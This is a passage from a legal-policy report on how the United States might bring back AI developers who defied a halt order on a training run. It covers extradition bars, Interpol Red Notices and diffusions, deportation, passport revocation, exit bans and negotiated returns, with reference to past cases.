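Parliament added the forum bar, for suspects who did much of what they are accused of in Britain, after McKinnon's case. In deciding whether extradition would be in the interests of justice, the judge considers:

- where most of the harm occurred or was meant to occur
- the interests of any victims
- a prosecutor's view that Britain is not the best place for a trial
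- whether the evidence could be available in Britain
- delay
- whether one country could try all the suspects together
- the suspect's ties to Britain.

Love won on forum as well as health. The High Court accepted the forum argument because his ties to Britain were so important to his care, even though most of the alleged harm was in the United States. It told British prosecutors to try to bring their own case, but no trial is known to have followed.

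In 2018 the High Court also refused to extradite Stuart Scott, a former HSBC currency trader whom American prosecutors accused of profiting from advance knowledge of a client's $3.5 billion order. Scott lived and worked in Britain, and the client was a British company. But Mike Lynch, the founder of the software company Autonomy, failed to block his extradition on forum grounds. American prosecutors accused him of deceiving Hewlett-Packard into paying too much for Autonomy. Much of the alleged fraud took place in Britain, but the buyer was American. Britain extradited him in 2023, and a San Francisco jury acquitted him the following year.

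The suspects would need this bar only if the request had already passed the dual-criminality test, for example because the charge was fraud. If the research director, a British citizen living in Britain, had deceived a British cloud provider, the case would closely resemble Scott's, but if the provider was in Seattle, it would be closer to Lynch's. The chief executive, who had only recently moved to Britain, would have weaker ties to the country.

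If the charge were defying the halt order itself, it would be hard to say where the harm occurred, because an unfinished model might not have harmed anyone. American lawyers would argue that the company had defied the US government and that a trial in the United States could deal with all three suspects. Their case would be easier if British prosecutors did not want to prosecute. A prosecutor can end the forum argument by certifying that Britain has decided not to prosecute because the evidence is insufficient, because a trial would not be in the public interest, or because it would expose sensitive material. The suspect can challenge the certificate only on appeal.

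### Refusals that last

A developer who flees to the United States has less protection under human-rights law. American judges generally refuse to consider how the requesting state will treat a suspect, a principle called the rule of non-inquiry. They leave the question to the Secretary of State, who must not surrender anyone likely to face torture. If Britain requested the developer's extradition under ControlAI's draft, a possible life sentence would not be grounds for an American judge to refuse.

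| Request | Longest sentence | Strongest objection | Could an assurance answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the United States to Britain | 20 years | Severe mental illness, or forum for a suspect with strong British ties | Sometimes for illness; not for forum |
| From the United States to Britain | Mandatory life | No adequate review of the sentence | Probably, if prosecutors dropped the charge carrying life |
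| From Britain to France or Germany | Life | Overcrowded prisons | Yes |
| From Britain to the United States | Life | None that a judge would normally consider | The Secretary of State would decide |
| From China to a country in the European Convention | Any | Ill-treatment in detention | Rarely |

If the requesting state can resolve a human-rights objection by giving an assurance, the objection usually only delays extradition. The suspect may win one hearing, but the case continues once the state gives a suitable assurance. A suspect who has lost every British appeal can still apply to the European Court of Human Rights, which may tell Britain not to extradite until the court has considered the case.

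A successful forum objection is harder to reverse, because the United States cannot change where the suspects worked or lived. A severe and lasting illness may also prevent extradition permanently. But neither cancels the American charges, so a research director who avoided extradition in London could still be arrested on a trip to another country.

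## Interpol Red Notices and the neutrality rule

To have a suspect arrested on a trip abroad, American prosecutors would probably ask Interpol for a Red Notice, which goes to the police of all 196 member countries. Interpol reviews each request before publishing a notice, and its constitution forbids it from engaging in political activity. A request based on defying a halt order would have a good chance of approval if the UN Security Council or a broad treaty had imposed the halt, but a poor one if the United States had acted alone.

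### How police get a notice and what they do with it

Every member country has a National Central Bureau to handle its dealings with Interpol. The American bureau belongs to the Justice Department. According to the human-rights group Freedom for Eurasia, the British one is in Manchester and is part of the National Crime Agency. American prosecutors would send their request through the bureau in Washington to the General Secretariat, Interpol's permanent staff, based in France.

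Interpol's *Rules on the Processing of Data* (2024) list what a Red Notice request must contain. The bureau has to identify the suspect, name the charge and the law, state the maximum sentence, refer to a valid arrest warrant and briefly describe the facts, including the time and place of the crime. It must also have assurances that its government will seek extradition after an arrest. The Justice Department therefore could not properly request a notice just to make it harder for the engineer to travel.

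Interpol cannot arrest anyone, and a Red Notice does not oblige any country to make an arrest. According to Zivla, a lawyer who specializes in Interpol cases, some countries treat a notice as enough for a provisional arrest, while others require a judge's approval or further steps under national law. American police may not arrest a person on a Red Notice alone.

British police can arrest someone without a warrant at the request of the United States or a few other trusted countries. The National Crime Agency must first certify that the offense is serious and would be punishable by three years or more in prison in Britain. It could not certify a charge of defying a halt order, because Britain has no such offense. A Red Notice on that charge would therefore be of little use in Britain, but more useful in a country where police arrest first and leave the courts to decide dual criminality.

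A notice can also stay in force after an extradition request fails. If a British court refused to surrender the research director, Interpol would tell other countries about the refusal and consider the court's reasons, but it would not have to cancel the notice.

Apart from arrest, the effects can include visa refusals, banking problems and career damage, according to Zivla. JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026) describes Igor Pestrikov, a Russian businessman who fled abroad after refusing in 2022 to sell metal products to buyers chosen by the government. Russia circulated an alert for him through Interpol. During the two years it was active, banks froze his accounts and he could not rent an apartment.

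### How many requests fail

Interpol issued 15,548 Red Notices in 2024, more than in any previous year, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Increasing number of Interpol Red Notices issued*. That year it also refused or cancelled 2,462 notices and diffusions (alerts that countries send each other directly), up from 1,598 in 2023.

Few of those decisions were about politics. Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Deleted or cancelled Interpol notices and diffusions in 2024* attributes 194 to the neutrality rule and 111 to the rule on human rights. The other 2,157 were made for reasons such as a request that did not meet the criteria or a country that did not cooperate. These figures are not a refusal rate for Red Notices, because they include diffusions and cancellations of older notices.

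The reviewers belong to the Notices and Diffusions Task Force, which Interpol created in 2016, according to Interpol's *Compliance and review*. It has 45 staff to review more than 10,000 Red Notices a year, who must presume under the rules that countries act in good faith, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Reform on paper*. Bad requests do get through. Peters & Peters' *INTERPOL abuse identified in latest Freedom House report* (2026) cites investigative reporting that Interpol still approved a large majority of Russian requests after adding safeguards, and later removed many of them after complaints. A halt-order request might also get through, particularly one for the engineer, whose name a reviewer wouldn't recognize. Reviewers would probably look more closely at a request for a well-known chief executive.

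### A serious crime or a broken regulation

Article 83 of the data rules allows a Red Notice only for a "serious ordinary-law crime". For a suspect awaiting trial, the maximum sentence must be at least two years in prison. The Sanders-Casar bill's 20-year maximum easily meets this requirement, and the two-year offense in ControlAI's draft just meets it. An 18-month maximum would not, although it would be enough for most extradition treaties.

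The greater difficulty is that Article 83 excludes violations of administrative laws and regulations. Interpol's list of examples, as Zivla summarizes it, covers licensing violations, as well as regulatory breaches that involve no personal gain, corruption, fraud or serious harm.

The suspects would argue that they had broken this kind of rule, because a halt order is an instruction from officials to a company and an unfinished model has not hurt anyone. Prosecutors could reply that Congress does not set a 20-year maximum sentence for paperwork offenses, and that the chief executive expected to make a fortune from the model. The argument about profit would not help much against an engineer on an ordinary salary.

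An administrative violation can still support a notice if its purpose was to make a serious crime easier, or if police suspect a link to organized crime. British prosecutors acting under ControlAI's draft could say that the developers ignored an emergency direction in order to build superintelligence, which is a separate and more serious offense in the draft. They would need evidence of that aim, and a large training run alone would not show it.

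When a request includes several offenses, only one has to meet the conditions in Article 83. American prosecutors could therefore add a charge of fraud or chip smuggling to strengthen a request that might otherwise look like a regulatory dispute. Each charge would still have to comply with Interpol's other rules, including neutrality.

The General Secretariat can also publish a notice for a lesser offense if it considers the case of "particular importance" to international police cooperation. Neither the rules nor the published decisions define this phrase, as Zivla points out. A government that believed a training run could cause a catastrophe would try to use it. But this exception only relaxes Article 83, so the request would still have to pass the political test.

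### The political test

Article 3 of Interpol's constitution strictly forbids "any intervention or activities of a political, military, religious or racial character". Interpol's *Repository of Practice* (2024), its staff guide, explains how staff apply this rule to individual requests. They do not weigh the evidence of guilt. They refuse a request if the offense is purely political. If the offense also involves an ordinary crime, they weigh its political side against its criminal side under the predominance test, which Interpol borrowed from extradition law in 1951.

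Defying a halt order could count as purely political, because the guide uses that label for acts that harm only the public interest. But Interpol normally treats election fraud as an ordinary crime because the law against it protects each person's right to vote. Prosecutors could similarly argue that a halt order protects people's lives.

If the government had also forbidden AI researchers to leave the country and the engineer had left anyway, a request for a Red Notice on that charge alone would almost certainly fail the test. Interpol regards leaving a country illegally as a pure political offense and generally will not help find someone wanted only for that.

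Under the predominance test, reviewers consider the offense, who the suspect is, which country is asking, whether another country objects, what international law requires, the effect on Interpol's neutrality and the general background. A chief executive who led a peaceful campaign against the halt order could therefore cite the campaign at Interpol, although an American court would look for a violent uprising.

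An objection from the country of refuge could also matter. In the guide's example, a country protests against a notice for one of its citizens and says the corruption charge is really political. Interpol may refuse the notice, depending on the arguments. The United Arab Emirates could make such a protest if it had given the research director a passport.

International obligations can help prosecutors. According to the guide, Interpol would usually publish a notice for someone who exported dual-use goods without a license, particularly if the goods could help make nuclear weapons. The Security Council's Resolution 1540 requires every country to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from private groups, so the missing license is also an international matter. American lawyers might try to apply the same resolution to a model that could help design such weapons. That argument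 would be weak if the developers were building a general-purpose model and had no interest in weapons.

### What the sanctions cases suggest

The nearest guidance for a halt order is the *Repository*'s chapter on sanctions, which Interpol updated in November 2024. It covers people who broke one country's restrictions on dealing with another and gives 22 anonymous examples, nearly all of them diffusions. The chapter does not cover AI, so applying it to a halt order is an inference.

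Interpol divides sanctions by their source. Sanctions that carry out a Security Council resolution generally raise no problem under Article 3, and those based on a multilateral treaty are likely to be acceptable. If one country or region imposed the sanctions without such backing, reviewers look at their purpose, apply the predominance test and ask whether the international community agrees with them.

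Of the 15 examples in that last group, Interpol accepted four, all involving weapons or goods with military uses, and refused 11. Interpol chose the examples to illustrate its rules, so the numbers do not show how often such requests succeed. In these examples, the factors that counted against a request were ordinary goods, a suspect's links to a foreign government, and public statements that turned a criminal case into a dispute between countries.

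Officials' public statements mattered a great deal. Interpol accepted a request in a case where officials announced that sensitive technology must be kept from their country's adversaries but did not accuse the importing country's government of taking part. It refused a request in another case, where the goods also had military uses but a press release described the case as a threat to a region's balance of power and officials linked it to another member country's nuclear program. American officials who wanted a notice for the chief executive would therefore be wise not to say that the training run would help China win the AI race.

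That could be difficult if the halt order rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which requires the president to find an "unusual and extraordinary threat". In one of the refused cases, officials had cited an executive order with a finding in almost those words. The wording was not the only problem in that case, since the goods had no military use and other countries did not generally support the sanctions. But if a halt order were issued under the act, suspects could show Interpol a very similar document.

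### Halts by the UN, a treaty or one country

Suppose the Security Council ordered every country to prevent training runs above 10^25 operations, and Congress then made such runs a crime. By analogy with sanctions, Interpol would probably accept an American request for a Red Notice. Reviewers would still compare the American law with the resolution. If Congress had set a lower limit of 10^24, a run between the two limits would break only the American rule, and Interpol might treat a request based on that run as unilateral.

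Such a notice might remain valid after the halt ends. Interpol accepted a diffusion for a person who had sold dual-use goods to companies under UN sanctions, even though the sanctions covered only part of the period of the sales and had since ended. Getting the Security Council resolution would be harder, because the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto it.

A treaty would avoid the veto, but its weight with Interpol would depend on which countries joined. Interpol gives weight to treaties that reflect the position of many countries in different regions. A halt treaty that included the United States, China, India, Brazil and Nigeria would be more persuasive than one signed only by NATO members, even if the second had more signatures.

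Developers might flee to a country that has not joined the halt treaty. Interpol examines such cases separately, but it does not always require the country to have joined the treaty in question. It accepted diffusions for people who had exported nuclear-related goods from a member of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons to a non-member. The United States might cite that example against the developers. Their lawyers would answer that nearly every country has joined the nuclear treaty, while a new AI treaty might have only a few dozen members.

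The request would be weakest if the United States acted alone. Governments do not generally agree that large training runs should stop, and export controls on chips would not necessarily help prosecutors. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, can support a request because its lists show some international agreement. But the United States introduced its main controls on AI chips in 2022 outside that arrangement, and a developer who trains a model on chips already in Britain has not exported anything.

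A unilateral halt order would still have an advantage over most sanctions, which single out a country, because it could apply to every developer in the same way. Prosecutors could then say that it had no foreign-policy purpose. That argument would be much less convincing if the government had let its own military laboratories continue larger training runs, because the order might then seem designed to preserve American power.

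Interpol's decision could also depend on who owns the data center. Interpol refused a diffusion over dual-use exports partly because the suspect had exchanged emails about them with someone at the importing country's atomic energy agency. If the developers were working for a Gulf government's AI company, the case would similarly look like a dispute between two member countries. This would be less of a problem if the data center were in the same city but privately owned.

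A halt coalition might be able to change the practice through Interpol's General Assembly, where every member has a vote. In 1994 the Assembly reinterpreted Article 3 to allow work on genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, which Interpol had considered off limits. It could pass a similar resolution on forbidden training runs without amending the constitution. So far, the Assembly has addressed AI as a tool for criminals. At a meeting in Hong Kong that ended on December 3, 2026, delegates adopted resolutions on AI-enabled cybercrime and terrorism and on a common framework for catching fugitives, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (2026).

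### Adding an ordinary charge

Prosecutors who expected a refusal could ask for a notice on an ordinary charge alone. This would work best if that charge had little to do with the halt. Interpol once received requests for notices on two people accused of embezzlement, illegal enrichment and illegal emigration. It decided that the emigration charge was unconnected to the others, left it out and issued notices for the two financial crimes.

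Interpol does not separate charges when one offense served the other. It refused notices for two people accused of impersonation and related offenses because they had committed those offenses to leave their country illegally. A chief executive who lied to a cloud provider to hide a forbidden run could argue that the lie served the run in the same way. The outcome would depend partly on how serious the lie was. Fraud that exposed the provider to heavy losses would weigh more than a false description on an order form. If the chief executive had also embezzled company money to buy a house, Interpol could easily separate that charge.

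### Diffusions

A National Central Bureau can use a diffusion, like a Red Notice, to request an arrest. The bureau chooses which countries receive the diffusion, and Interpol records it in a database. The United States, for example, could send one to Canada, Japan and Malaysia and leave out countries that might warn the suspects.

Diffusions are also easier to send. The two-year minimum and the exclusion of administrative offenses appear only in the rules for Red Notices, and a bureau is supposed to use a diffusion when its request does not qualify for a notice. A halt-order offense with a maximum sentence of one year could therefore support a diffusion. Freedom for Eurasia adds that Interpol routinely checks only Red Notices before they go out. Foreign police might act on a diffusion before Interpol has considered whether it is political.

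Article 3 still applies to diffusions. If Interpol later finds that one breaks the rule, it can remove the data from its files, but it cannot undo an arrest.

### Challenging a notice

The Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files works somewhat like a court. Suspects can ask it what information Interpol holds on them and request the deletion of a notice or diffusion. JURIST reports that in 2024 the Commission removed at least 322 notices it considered unjustified. The Commission also removed the alert for Pestrikov, who had argued that Russia's case against him was political. A developer who defied one government's halt order could make a similar argument.

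Lawyers may also write to the Commission before any notice exists. ECBA (2026), a report by European criminal defense lawyers, has a chapter on these "pre-emptive requests". Such a letter would be an obvious precaution for a chief executive who had publicly rejected a halt order. Lawyers could use it to send Interpol the president's statements about the case before the American request arrived.

The Commission is supposed to answer a request for access within four months and a request for deletion within nine, but it has often been late. It depends on the General Secretariat for the files, and some of the Secretariat's replies took up to six months in 2024, according to *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026). Under amendments from November 2025, the Secretariat has 45 days to say whether it holds any data on the person.

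The same amendments could cause new delays. If the Secretariat is reviewing the data itself, the Commission must wait for that review to finish, and the review has no firm deadline. The Commission can order temporary measures, such as blocking a notice while it considers the complaint, but Bromund and colleagues fear that the new rule could prevent it from doing so in time. A research director in a foreign jail might then face extradition based on a notice that the Commission would later delete. More changes may follow, since Interpol's *Call for contributions from Civil Society* invited comments for another review of the Commission's statute in July 2026.

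Winning before the Commission would make travel safer for the research director, but it would not cancel the American arrest warrant or stop a court from considering an extradition request that the United States had already made.

### Asking the police directly

Police can also send each other free-text messages over Interpol's network, and in 2021 its members were exchanging more than 28 million a year. An American officer could send one through the bureau in Washington to ask police in another country whether the engineer had arrived there, or to ask for an arrest under that country's law. Interpol does not normally store such a message in its police databases, so there may be no notice or diffusion for the engineer to challenge.

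Messages must also comply with Article 3, but hardly anyone checks them. Since 2024, the General Secretariat has generally had no access to messages unless the sender includes it as a recipient. The 2025 amendments placed a similar restriction on the Commission, which can access messages only if a recipient agrees or the Commission learns of a possible violation. Bromund and colleagues expect abusive governments to exploit these restrictions. JURIST reports that the BBC has found that countries already use messages instead of notices to trace people abroad.

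The United States does not need Interpol when it knows which country a suspect is in. It can ask that country for a provisional arrest under their extradition treaty, as it did with Canada for Meng Wanzhou. Interpol's neutrality rule does not apply to such a request, so a refusal by Interpol would not protect the chief executive from arrest in a country willing to help.

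## Deportation, arrest in transit and other ways of getting a suspect back

A suspect facing extradition can have a hearing, appeal and raise many objections. The United States could avoid most of this if the country of refuge deported the suspect, if police arrested the suspect in a less protective country, or if the suspect agreed to return. It could also try to stop suspects from leaving in the first place. These methods would work best against the chief executive, who is American. Most would not work against the research director, a British citizen living in Britain, while the director stayed there.

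### Deportation and disguised extradition

Deportation is an immigration decision, so it does not require an extradition treaty or a crime under the host country's law. According to the US Department of Justice, American officials may ask a country to deport or expel a fugitive who is neither its citizen nor a lawful resident. A fugitive who later challenges the removal as illegal in an American court will generally lose, because those courts can try defendants regardless of how they arrived.

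The United Arab Emirates has expelled a suspect to the United States without an extradition treaty. In June 2020 Dubai police arrested Ramon Abbas, a Nigerian social-media celebrity known as Hushpuppi, whom American prosecutors accused of laundering money from online fraud. He was in Chicago within weeks, and he later pleaded guilty and received a sentence of more than 11 years. But Abbas was of no value to the Emirati government, while the chief executive would bring it a leading AI company. The government might expel the chief executive only if Washington threatened its supply of AI chips.

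A government can also act against a business figure without a criminal case. CNA's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore* (2026) reports that Singapore has banned Huang after an investigation of Megaspeed, a company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, even though the investigation found insufficient evidence that she had committed any offense. Such a ban does not deliver the person to another country.

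In Britain, the Home Secretary can deport foreigners whose presence is not "conducive to the public good". The research director is exempt as a British citizen. The chief executive would normally go to the United States. The engineer would normally go to their own country, although British law also allows removal to any country likely to admit them.

Lawyers use the term "disguised extradition" for a deportation whose real purpose is to deliver a suspect to foreign prosecutors. In 1962 the United States wanted Robert Soblen, who had fled after an American court convicted him of spying for the Soviet Union. Israel expelled him, but he stabbed himself on the flight and ended up in a London hospital. Britain's extradition treaty with the United States did not cover espionage, so the Home Secretary instead ordered his deportation to the United States.

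The Court of Appeal upheld the order. It said the Home Secretary could not lawfully deport Soblen just because the United States had asked for him, but could deport him if he genuinely thought Soblen's presence was bad for Britain. Soblen could not prove an improper motive, partly because the government kept its messages with Washington secret. He took a fatal overdose before his deportation flight. British courts have since gained more power to examine government documents, so the chief executive might have a better chance of proving such a motive.

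The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Bozano* (1986) that France had carried out a disguised extradition that violated Lorenzo Bozano's right to liberty. An Italian court had convicted him of murder in his absence, and a French court had refused to extradite him. French police then seized him, drove him through the night to the Swiss border and handed him to the Swiss police. Switzerland extradited him to Italy, where he remained in prison after the ruling.

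If a British court refused to extradite the chief executive because defying a halt order is not a crime in Britain, and the Home Secretary ordered deportation the next morning, the case would look a lot like *Bozano*. The order would be easier to defend if the Home Secretary had acted before any American request, on advice that the training run endangered Britain. Either way, the chief executive's lawyers would have to stop the deportation before the flight left, because an American court would probably not send their client back.

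### Canceling a passport

The US State Department may revoke the passport of an American citizen subject to an outstanding warrant. The US Department of Justice explains that a fugitive can then lose the right to live in a foreign country and be deported. The Supreme Court has also allowed revocation without a criminal charge. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), it upheld the revocation of a former CIA officer's passport because his activities abroad, which included exposing American agents, were damaging national security.

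Revoking a fugitive's passport can strand them in a country that won't hand them over. In June 2013 the United States canceled the passport of Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor who had leaked secret documents and was then in Hong Kong. He still flew to Moscow, and says he planned to continue to Latin America. He could not travel further and spent more than a month in the airport's transit zone before Russia gave him asylum. Russia, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, made him a citizen in 2022.

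The chess champion Bobby Fischer's case is closer to a halt-order case because American prosecutors charged him with breaking sanctions. They brought the charge under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act after he played a match in Yugoslavia in 1992. The State Department later revoked his passport, and in July 2004 Japanese officials detained him at an airport for using it. Japan planned to deport him to the United States, so the Americans did not have to persuade a Japanese court that playing chess in Yugoslavia was a crime. But Iceland gave Fischer citizenship in March 2005, and Japan let him go there. A government that wanted the chief executive's AI company could also offer the executive citizenship.

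South Korea had more success with Do Kwon, a cryptocurrency founder who had left the country before prosecutors sought his arrest for fraud. It canceled his passport, and in March 2023 police in Montenegro caught him trying to fly to Dubai with a forged Costa Rican one. Montenegro eventually sent him to the United States, which had also charged him.

The United States can cancel only American passports, so this method does not affect the research director or the engineer. It would also have little effect on a chief executive with a second nationality.

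### Arrest on a journey

A suspect who is safe from extradition in one country may risk arrest by traveling to another. Meng Wanzhou and Volkswagen's Oliver Schmidt were both arrested while traveling. If a suspect enters the United States, the police can arrest them without extradition. If the suspect travels to a third country, the United States would still need extradition, but it could choose to seek the arrest in a country whose law suited its case.

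For the research director, that country might be Canada. On a trip to Toronto, the director would lose the protection of being at home, and Canada's Extradition Act allows surrender whether or not Canada could have prosecuted the same act if it had been committed abroad. This favors the requesting state more than Britain's mirror-image test does, although the conduct would still have to match an offense in Canadian law.

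Prosecutors who announce charges warn other developers but also give the suspects a reason not to travel. They can instead ask a court to keep the charges sealed, and a suspect may then take a trip they would otherwise have canceled. Secrecy would probably work better against an engineer than against a chief executive who has publicly defied the government and would expect charges.

The arresting country may also receive a rival request. Greek police arrested Alexander Vinnik, a Russian accused of laundering billions of dollars through a cryptocurrency exchange, while he was on vacation in July 2017. The United States and France both requested his extradition, and so did Russia, over a much smaller alleged fraud. Greece sent him to France first, and he did not reach the United States until August 2022. A country that receives several requests for the same person usually weighs the seriousness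 of the offenses, where they took place, the person's nationality and the dates of the requests. A country protecting the research director could accuse the director of a minor crime at home and file its own request.

American agents sometimes trick a suspect into traveling. In 2000 the FBI set up a fake computer-security company called Invita and invited two Russian hackers, Vasily Gorshkov and Alexey Ivanov, to job interviews in Seattle. The FBI arrested them after they demonstrated their skills. Russia would not have extradited them. A fake job offer might work on an engineer who wanted to leave the company, but a famous chief executive would be more suspicious.

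The US Department of Justice requires a senior official's approval for these "lures". Some countries refuse to extradite a person who was tricked into entering their territory, and the country the person left may regard the trick as a crime or a violation of its sovereignty. Luring the engineer directly to the United States would therefore be safest for prosecutors.

### Negotiated return

Suspects can also return voluntarily in exchange for a lighter charge or sentence. In a plea agreement, the defendant admits to a crime on agreed terms, which a judge must approve. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but drop it later if the defendant meets certain conditions. Such an agreement does not have to require the defendant to return, as Meng's case showed.

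Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, lived in the United Arab Emirates while American prosecutors investigated him. In November 2023 he flew to Seattle and pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective program against money laundering. He resigned as chief executive, and Binance agreed to pay more than $4 billion. The judge did not let him return to the Emirates before sentencing, then gave him four months in prison instead of the three years prosecutors had requested. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

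A similar deal in a halt-order case could cover both the suspect and the training run. Prosecutors could offer leniency if the company stopped the run, deleted the half-trained model and let inspectors check its chip logs. Inspectors could use the logs to confirm that the chips had stopped, but they would find it much harder to confirm that nobody had kept a copy of the model.

Binance had a strong reason to settle because it wanted to stay in business internationally. An AI company that depended on American customers or Nvidia's chips would have a similar reason, while one with a Gulf government as its owner and main customer might not. Leniency could encourage other developers to break the order first and bargain later. Prosecutors could reduce this problem by setting a deadline for good terms, early enough that the training run could still be stopped.

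The engineer would have less to bargain with than the chief executive, but could offer testimony and access logs. In return, prosecutors could promise not to bring charges and give a written guarantee against arrest on arrival. The research director would have the least reason to accept a deal, because staying home in Britain already offers considerable protection.

### Exit bans and the Manus founders

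China already restricts travel by people who work in AI. It does this to keep technology and talent in the country, but a government could use the same methods to enforce a halt order.

The best-known case involves Manus, an AI company founded in Beijing that moved to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced it was buying the company for about $2 billion. The following March, Chinese officials summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. The officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign-investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* adds that they could still travel within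 the country.

On April 27 China's planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Chinese investors then raised money to buy back Meta's shares. In October, *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026), in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, cited a source who said China had lifted both exit bans. Xiao was already in Singapore on September 28, when Manus launched a new version of its product.

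China undid a deal by a company that had moved abroad, without extraditing anyone from Singapore. It is hard to tell how much the exit bans contributed, because the government had also prohibited the purchase. China could impose the bans only because both founders went to Beijing when officials summoned them. Fortune (2026) notes that China routinely bars people who may face an investigation from leaving, so other founders now know the risk of answering such a summons. A chief executive who had openly defied a halt order would be unlikely to go.

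China has also restricted travel by people who are not under investigation. Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (May 2026) cited unnamed sources who said leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Companies have asked top researchers to hand over their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. By September the approval rule covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Including relatives makes it harder for an executive to leave for good, because the family might have to stay behind.

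A Chinese regulation that took effect on September 15, 2026, gives some exit bans a clearer legal basis. Under the regulation, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), government departments may ban Chinese citizens from leaving the country for breaking technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no maximum length for these bans. Citizens who have endangered national security through illegal activity abroad can face a ban of six months to three years after they return. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban, unless doing so could harm national security or a criminal investigation. China's internet regulator says the rules do not target ordinary travelers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*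 (2026).

If China issued a halt order, it could therefore use its existing system to keep many developers at home. The United States has no general system of exit permits, and the Supreme Court held in *Kent v. Dulles* (1958) that freedom to travel abroad is part of the liberty the Constitution protects. The government could still revoke the chief executive's passport before departure, and citizens generally need a valid one to leave. If prosecutors had already charged the chief executive, a court could make surrendering the passport a condition of bail.

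Federal regulations give the government more power over foreigners. Officials may stop a foreigner from leaving if an investigation requires their presence, or if their technical knowledge could help an enemy defeat American military operations. The investigation rule could apply to the engineer, and also to the research director if the director had been working in California when the order came. Neither rule would help against staff who already lived abroad.

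In 1950 the United States invoked its power to keep foreigners in the country and stopped Qian Xuesen, a leading Chinese rocket engineer at the California Institute of Technology, from returning to China. Officials suspected him of being a communist, which he denied. He lived under restrictions for five years, until the government let him go during negotiations over Americans held in China. He then led the development of China's missiles. The ban delayed his work for China, but the experience may have made him more willing to do it.

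Exit bans also do not stop digital work from leaving the country. The chief executive could stay in San Francisco, send the half-trained model to Britain and let the research director finish it there, though the chief executive would still be within reach of the American police. A ban could prompt people to leave before it covers them. InternetUA reports Bloomberg's view that China's restrictions may force ambitious AI specialists to decide early in their careers whether to stay or go. A government planning a halt order might therefore have to impose travel restrictions before announcing the order.

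### Abduction

American courts can try a defendant whom American agents have kidnapped abroad. In *United States v. Alvarez-Machain* (1992), the Supreme Court allowed the trial of a Mexican doctor accused of helping to torture an American drug agent. Men paid by the US Drug Enforcement Administration had seized the doctor in Guadalajara and flown him to Texas. The court held that the extradition treaty with Mexico did not prohibit the kidnapping. The trial judge later acquitted the doctor for lack of evidence. Mexico protested the kidnapping and asked the United States to extradite suspects in it.

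British courts may refuse to try a suspect who was brought to the country unlawfully. In *Bennett* (1993), a New Zealander accused of fraud said that British and South African police had worked together to bring him to London without extradition proceedings. The House of Lords held that a court can halt a prosecution if the authorities have deliberately ignored extradition procedures and broken the law to obtain the defendant. In 1999 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of Nicholas Mullen, who was linked to the IRA, because British officials had arranged his unlawful deportation from Zimbabwe.

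Seizing someone in another country without that country's consent violates its sovereignty, whatever the courts at home decide. The US Department of Justice requires prosecutors to get approval before attempting it. The United States still does it in extreme cases. In January 2026 its forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York to face drug charges. Seizing the research director in London would be a crime in Britain and would damage relations with a country whose help the United States would need to stop the training run.

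### Which suspects each method could reach

The table assumes that the United States issued the halt order and that all three suspects are now in Britain.

| Method | Chief executive (American) | Research director (British) | Engineer (from a third country) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deportation | Possible, normally to the United States | Not possible | Possible, but normally to the engineer's own country |
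| Passport revocation | Possible, but weaker if the executive has a second nationality | Not possible | Not possible |
| Arrest on a journey | Possible, but the executive would expect it | Possible outside Britain | Possible, including on a visit home |
| Negotiated return | Likely if the company needs American customers or chips | Unlikely | Likely in exchange for evidence |
| Exit ban | Too late unless the executive returns | Too late unless the director visits the United States | Too late unless the engineer visits the United States |

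After moving to Abu Dhabi, the research director would depend on the government's goodwill or on a new Emirati passport to avoid expulsion, because the Emirates could expel a British citizen as easily as an American.

### Life in one safe country

A suspect whom the United States cannot reach may still be unable to travel safely. That risk would affect the chief executive and the engineer differently, but it would not stop the training run, because the executive can direct it by video and the engineer already works at the data center.

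The chief executive would find it harder to run the business. Investors, chip suppliers and customers might be unwilling to deal with a fugitive, and the chief executive could not safely attend a product launch in another country, as Xiao did in Singapore. The United States could also freeze the chief executive's American assets, and many foreign banks might then close the chief executive's accounts. The host government would gain power over the company, because it could demand a share of the business or access to the model in return for protection. A wealthy executive could at least bring their family over and pay for lawyers.

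The engineer's daily work might hardly change, but the personal consequences could be greater. The engineer could be arrested on a trip home to see a sick parent. The engineer's visa probably depends on the job, so if the company closed or dismissed the engineer after the run, the host country might deport them to a country that would extradite them. Other AI companies might not want to hire someone facing American charges. The engineer would also earn much less than the chief executive if the model succeeded. Prosecutors would therefore probably find it easier to persuade the engineer to leave the project, especially if they made the offer before the engineer moved abroad.

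## How long extradition takes, compared with a training run

Even if the United States overcame every legal obstacle, the suspects might finish their training run before being extradited. A large run lasts about three months. European Union courts take about two months on average to decide a contested case, but a contested American request to Britain takes closer to a year. A wealthy suspect with good lawyers can prolong the process to three years or more.

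### Official averages

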